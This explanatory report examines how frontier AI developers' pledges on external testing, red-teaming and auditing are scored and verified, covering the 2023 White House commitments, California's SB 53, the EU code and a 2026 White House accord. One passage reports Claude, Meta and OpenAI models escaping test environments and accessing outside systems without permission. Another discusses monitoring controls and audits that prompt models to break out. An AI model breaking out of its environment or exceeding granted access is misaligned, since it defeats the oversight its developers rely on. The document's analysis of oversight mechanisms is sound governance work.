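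Another dispute is over when to test models that only a company's staff use. Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that some evaluations should happen during training and before internal deployment, because someone could steal the weights or the company could use the model to develop further AI. The Future of Life Institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before staff use a model widely, instead of afterwards. Developers can answer that staff use is a way to find faults, and that giving outsiders every prototype would increase the risk of leaks.

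The companies have the better case based on the text. The third White House commitment explicitly protects "unreleased" model weights, so the drafters had unreleased models in mind and chose to require security for them, while limiting the promise of outside experts to public releases. The specific sentence under the first commitment's headline is a better guide than the headline itself, which critics can cite because it mentions red-teaming of "models or systems" without that limit.

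A promise about public releases arguably doesn't cover restricted models. This is a large gap, because developers are more likely to restrict a model the more dangerous it is. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in 2026, and notes that companies now judge some of their systems too consequential to release without robust restrictions.

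### One release under four standards

The invented release shows how these choices affect a verdict. Suppose the model is its developer's best and ahead of every rival, so every version of the pledge covers it. Biologists and security specialists at the paid firm run their own tests and try to get around the safeguards. The developer's staff cover the remaining risks on the White House list. According to the system card, an external firm red-teamed the model before launch and found no critical problems.

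The developer passes under the White House wording because it drew on outside experts for a major release, and the commitment doesn't specify how much time or what access they must have. The two sentences also report a result, though a strict reader of the sixth commitment would want more. The government institute's later test doesn't affect whether the developer passes.

Wang and colleagues would probably give the release a zero if they scored it on its own. Their rubric requires a description of the outside team's role and activities, and they rejected similarly thin accounts from IBM and Salesforce. The developer could earn the point without further testing if it used its two sentences to report that six specialists spent two weeks trying to obtain weapon designs and working cyberattacks, and to describe what they obtained.

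The AI Safety Index has no pass mark for external testing, and the Future of Life Institute leaves reviewers to weigh how independent the testers were. In this case, the testing firm chose its own methods, but it had shallow access and depended on the developer for payment, and the developer summarised its work. A reviewer would probably give some credit, though less than for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose testers had deeper access. A reviewer who took the institute's survey question literally might give none, because the question is about testers with no financial ties to the company.

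The developer fails a strict standard based on Stein-Perlman's criteria, which requires that evaluators get access to at least a helpful-only model before deployment and be free to publish. The evaluation firm had neither that access nor the freedom to publish. The government institute might have had both, but its testing came too late.

Changing the facts changes the verdicts in different directions.

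| Change to the release | White House wording | 2025 rubric | AI Safety Index indicator | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Fail | Some credit | Fail |
| The two sentences describe the firm's role and activities | Pass | Pass | Some credit | Fail |
| The firm gets a helpful-only model and can publish | Pass | Fail | Much more credit | Pass |
| Only the institute tests the model, after launch | Arguable | Pass, if the developer describes the work | No credit | Fail |

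The testing is the best in the table when the firm gets a helpful-only model and the right to publish, but the release still fails the rubric. Wang and colleagues accepted only AI companies' own documents, so even a long report from the firm wouldn't make up for the developer's two vague sentences. With the last change, the testing comes too late to influence the release but can still pass, because the rubric has no deadline.

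### Whether scorers invent duties

A company that fails one of these standards can object that it never agreed to meet it. This objection is correct for the strict standard, because neither pledge mentions helpful-only models or a right to publish. A developer that provides neither hasn't broken its pledge, though it may have poor safety practices.

The objection also has some force against the 2025 rubric. The rubric's criteria call for an exercise devoted solely to external red-teaming, but the White House text describes a single red-teaming regime that includes outside experts. A company that put its staff and outside experts on one team could therefore keep the pledge but fail the indicator.

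The clearest example is the pledge on bug bounties. Companies promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Wang and colleagues scored each alternative as a separate indicator, so a company that did exactly what it had promised could get half marks. Adobe got half marks for adding its image generator to an existing programme. Five of the sixteen companies met one alternative and three met both, for an average score of 34%. If the researchers had scored the promise as written, eight companies would have counted as keeping it, and the average would have been 50%.

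Their main defence is that they had to interpret the wording, and they report that its ambiguity was a core source of disagreement between their two scorers. For the vaguest promises, such as protecting children, they say they applied a "minimum viable standard for public accountability" and gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct went against the promise. They were also more lenient than the text in places, such as by giving the external red-teaming point for a single exercise.

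This is a good answer where the text is vague, because nobody can score a "detailed" red-teaming regime without deciding how much detail is enough. The word "or" in the promise about bounties is clear, so the answer doesn't apply there. The timing of external testing falls in between, because the commitment sets no deadline but the opening statement of July 2023 gives scorers a reasonable basis for one. Scorers can meet most of the objection by reporting what the text requires separately from what they think a responsible company should do.

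### Writing a pledge that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments negotiating such pledges seek commitments that are precise, targeted at particular companies or roles, and verifiable by the public.

A precise commitment states a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. A pledge on external testing can easily specify who tests, which version they get and when they must finish. Specifying methods is riskier, since better ones may soon replace them. A pledge can also be precise about the wrong thing. For example, a rule requiring two weeks of external testing would have passed the invented release, despite the firm's shallow access. The researchers suggest putting technical details in an appendix, which governments could revise more often than the pledge itself. More demanding terms might put some companies off signing, but a shorter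 list of signatories with clear duties would probably be more useful than a long list without them.

Targeting means asking different things of companies that do different work. The researchers base this approach on a 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different obligations because they run different platforms. Under a similar pledge on external testing, a developer would have outsiders test the model itself, while a company that builds products on another company's model would have them test the product, including its tools and data access. Google and Amazon do both, so they would need both kinds of test. The weakness is that a developer and a product company could each assume the other had tested for a risk, so the pledge would have to assign each risk to one of them.

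To let the public verify compliance, the researchers suggest reports on what companies have done for each commitment, for instance six months after signing. That timing would work for a promise to set up a programme, but it is too slow for external testing before a release, because the public needs the information at launch. The reports would also be the companies' own accounts. Verification would be much stronger if the testers could confirm the dates and the access they had, even when their findings had to stay confidential.

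A pledge that followed all three recommendations might have a model developer promise the following:

- Before releasing a new model, it will give at least one evaluator that it doesn't own a helpful-only version for three weeks.
- It will do the same for any update that exceeds the last externally tested version by a stated margin on tests for dangerous capabilities.
- On the day of release, it will publish the evaluator's name, the dates, the version tested, the access given and the risks examined.
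- The evaluator will be free to confirm or dispute that account.

Companies might reject some of these terms, and three weeks may be too short for some tests. But a scorer could apply the terms without deciding what "major", "detailed" or "as appropriate" means. The invented release would fail because the firm had two weeks instead of three and never received a helpful-only model. The firm could confirm both facts.

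## Audits and legally required disclosure as evidence

Nearly all the evidence about the 2023 and 2024 pledges comes from the companies, which could leave out whatever they liked. Two changes may give scorers better evidence. Laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to report how much outsiders were involved in assessing a model's risks, which makes a company's silence easier to interpret. And in September 2026, six companies promised the White House that an independent auditor or evaluator would assess their safety controls. They have since agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026. An auditor can check records that the public never sees, but can also approve a company's controls without testing any of its models. The six companies also have no deadline for finishing the audits.

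### What a reporting duty changes

In the earlier example, eight of ten companies use outside testers but only four publish the fact, so the scorer measures a rate of 40%. If a law required all ten to say whether outsiders took part, and all ten obeyed, the scorer could measure the true rate of 80%. A company that left out the answer would be breaking the law even if it had used testers, so the scorer would be justified in counting the blank against it.

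The measured rate would still fall to 60% (0.8 × 1 × 0.75) if the scorer rejected two of the eight disclosures for lack of detail. The usefulness of a reporting duty therefore depends on what it requires companies to report.

Legally required disclosures would still be companies' own accounts of what they did. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to verify the industry's claims. The voluntary pledges had no such verifier. But readers outside government see mainly the companies' disclosures and have to trust that officials are checking them.

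### State laws in America

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a very large model. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

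The second duty requires a company to tell the public at launch whether outsiders helped to assess that particular model, a question the voluntary pledges left open. Google took 34 days to mention outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and five months to name them. Under SB 53, a company that did the same would probably be late in mentioning the testers but perhaps not in naming them, because it can describe the extent of outsiders' involvement without naming anyone.

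SB 53 doesn't require a developer to use outside testers or hire an auditor. A company that used nobody can comply by saying so. In effect, California has turned the Seoul promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved into a legal requirement for each model, backed by a fine. The law covers only catastrophic risks, so it produces no evidence about outside testing for bias and discrimination, which are on the White House list.

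SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A sentence about testers in a report under SB 53 therefore deserves somewhat more trust than the same sentence in a blog post, although the maximum fine is small for companies of this size.

The law took effect in January 2026, which complicates comparisons across that date. If more companies mention outside testers in 2026 than in 2025, they may be testing more or just reporting what they already did.

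SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. These are New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315. Laws that follow California's reporting model would give the public the same kind of information, which is the company's own account of its testers. A scorer should still check each law's rules on outsiders, because a state could copy the reporting system and add an audit, which would produce an outsider's account of the company.

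### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having both their own staff and qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, which are roughly the most capable ones. The main exceptions are for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a company that searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

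Under the code, external evaluation is the default, and a company has to justify leaving it out. The Seoul text said only "as appropriate", which left open when a company may do without outside evaluators. But the company gives its full report under the code to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, and the public gets at most a summary. The AI Office may therefore have better evidence about external testing that doesn't reach public scorecards.

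The code is also a poor basis for comparing companies, because they haven't all accepted it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter that year, which contains the provisions on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, so it wouldn't have broken the code if nobody outside the company had tested Muse Spark.

### The White House accord of September 2026

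On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) uses the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published the agreement, which has one page of text and one page for signatures, on Truth Social.

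Five of the six companies had made both the White House and the Seoul commitments. The sixth, xAI, now part of SpaceX, had made only the Seoul commitments. Amazon and Microsoft had made both earlier commitments but are not among the six.

According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
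2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The wording about hacking follows incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

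The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. They also point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. A scorer who finds one of these controls in place in 2027 can't assume the accord is the reason.

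Unlike the earlier pledges, this one has a government body that follows up on it. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates with them, which the accord had lacked. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

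| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and review whether it is keeping the accord |

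The last commitment is weaker than the others because a company only has to aim for it. It also shows that a committee of the company's own board will review compliance, while the task force sets dates and meets the signatories.

### Auditing controls and testing models

Suppose a company requires its own staff to test whether each new model would help with biological weapons before releasing it. An auditor checks the records of the last five releases and finds that staff tested the right version each time and that a manager read the results. The auditor can truthfully report that the control is working, even though nobody outside the company has tested any of the five models.

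The company in this example has satisfied the third point of the accord. It hasn't kept the first White House commitment of 2023, which calls for outside experts to take part in red-teaming, and Wang and colleagues would give it no credit for external red-teaming. It has something closer to the independent review of internal tests that the AI Safety Index looked for in 2026 and marked "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. That would improve the evidence, because scorers have had no way to confirm that companies ran their tests as described.

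A different auditor might test the same control by attacking it, for instance by telling a model to break out of its test environment and checking whether the company's monitoring detected the attempt. This would count as external testing because outsiders would be examining a safeguard directly. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose either an accountant who reads logs or a laboratory that runs experiments.

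The December announcement makes the difference even less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This could mean that both the team and the auditor will monitor the models, or that only the team will, which is how Stan reads it in the list of deadlines. The September text supports the second reading, because it has the outsider assess the controls.

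The accord's new controls apply during training as well as at release, whereas the White House's 2023 pledge to use outside experts covers major public releases. An auditor who checks the new controls could therefore see how a company handles a model that it never releases, or one that its staff use for months before release.

### What outsiders can check on 31 December

When the first deadline arrives, the public will be able to confirm very little.

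| Question | Can outsiders check it on 31 December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Has the company set out a roadmap for its controls? | Yes, because the commitment is to announce one |
| Has it hired an auditor? | Only if the company, the auditor or the government says so |
| Is the auditor independent? | Partly, if the company names the auditor, by looking for known financial ties |
| What does the audit cover, and what access does the auditor have? | Only if the company publishes the terms |
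| Are the controls working? | No, because the auditor may not have started |
| Did outsiders test a particular model before its release? | Not from the hiring of an auditor |

Neither Mascellino nor Rugaber and colleagues mention a duty to publish the auditor's report. Under the fourth point, the report goes to the board committee. A company could therefore do everything the accord asks, receive a damning report and fix the problems without the public learning anything. Casper and colleagues counted developers' public responses to outsiders' findings, so their count would not include such a case.

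The deadlines are also in an awkward order. An auditor needs a standard against which to judge a control, but the companies have until the end of January to adopt their minimum standards, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. The parties have also yet to fully define the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the meeting.

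Companies may want their new auditors to help write the standards. That would make good use of the month, but the auditors would then be assessing controls they had helped design. If a board committee meets by 31 January, it will probably have to review compliance before any auditor has finished, relying on management's account.

### Arguments over the accord

The best argument for this approach is that auditors can see evidence that other outsiders can't. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, whereas an auditor with access to test logs and release records could check them. Auditing a company's controls also works well when the company updates its models constantly, because a control that works should apply to every update, while outside testers can examine only a few versions.

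Supporters can add that the alternative was probably no federal agreement. Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation, Duball reports, and Trump opposes new rules. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord isn't the only thing the companies will ever do and that "this is a start". Within ten weeks of signing, the companies had at least agreed to dates, which the 2023 commitments never included. Londono (2026), at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

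The most specific criticism comes from Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, and independent checks on assessors' quality. The gaps are real, though Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably gain business from such rules.

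Meta's recent testers show why independence is a problem, because some of their work was advising Meta on its own tests. If Meta hired one of them as its auditor, that adviser might have to judge tests it had helped design. Meta could also choose Scale AI, which it partly owns. By Desai's account, the accord would not clearly rule out either choice.

Desai also doubts that one kind of firm can do the whole job. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and controls. AICPA, the accountants' body, and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents, have begun to offer both services together, with technical tests repeated every quarter. A company that hired only assurance professionals would meet the December deadline but learn little about its models.

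Other critics think that even a good auditor would have too little power. Two weeks before the accord, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). These tools include measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed safety checks, and an obligation to fix what testers find. Without them and a clear division of responsibilities, evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise". The accord says that companies should fix identified problems, but the auditor reports to the board and has no evident way to warn anyone else if the board does nothing.

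Earlier in September, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed giving such teams "employee-like access" to verify whether a company followed its safety practices. An embedded evaluator could both read the records and test the models, which would remove much of the ambiguity in the phrase "auditor or evaluator". Trump seemed to doubt that outsiders could do this, telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

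People may also treat hiring an auditor as evidence that a company's models were tested externally. If all six companies meet the deadline, somebody could report in January that 100% of signatories have independent external oversight. That would look like a large improvement on the eight of sixteen that Wang and colleagues credited with external red-teaming, but the two figures measure different things. xAI, one of the six, specified no outside tester in its system card for Grok 4.1. It could hire an auditor on 31 December and still release its next model without any external testing.
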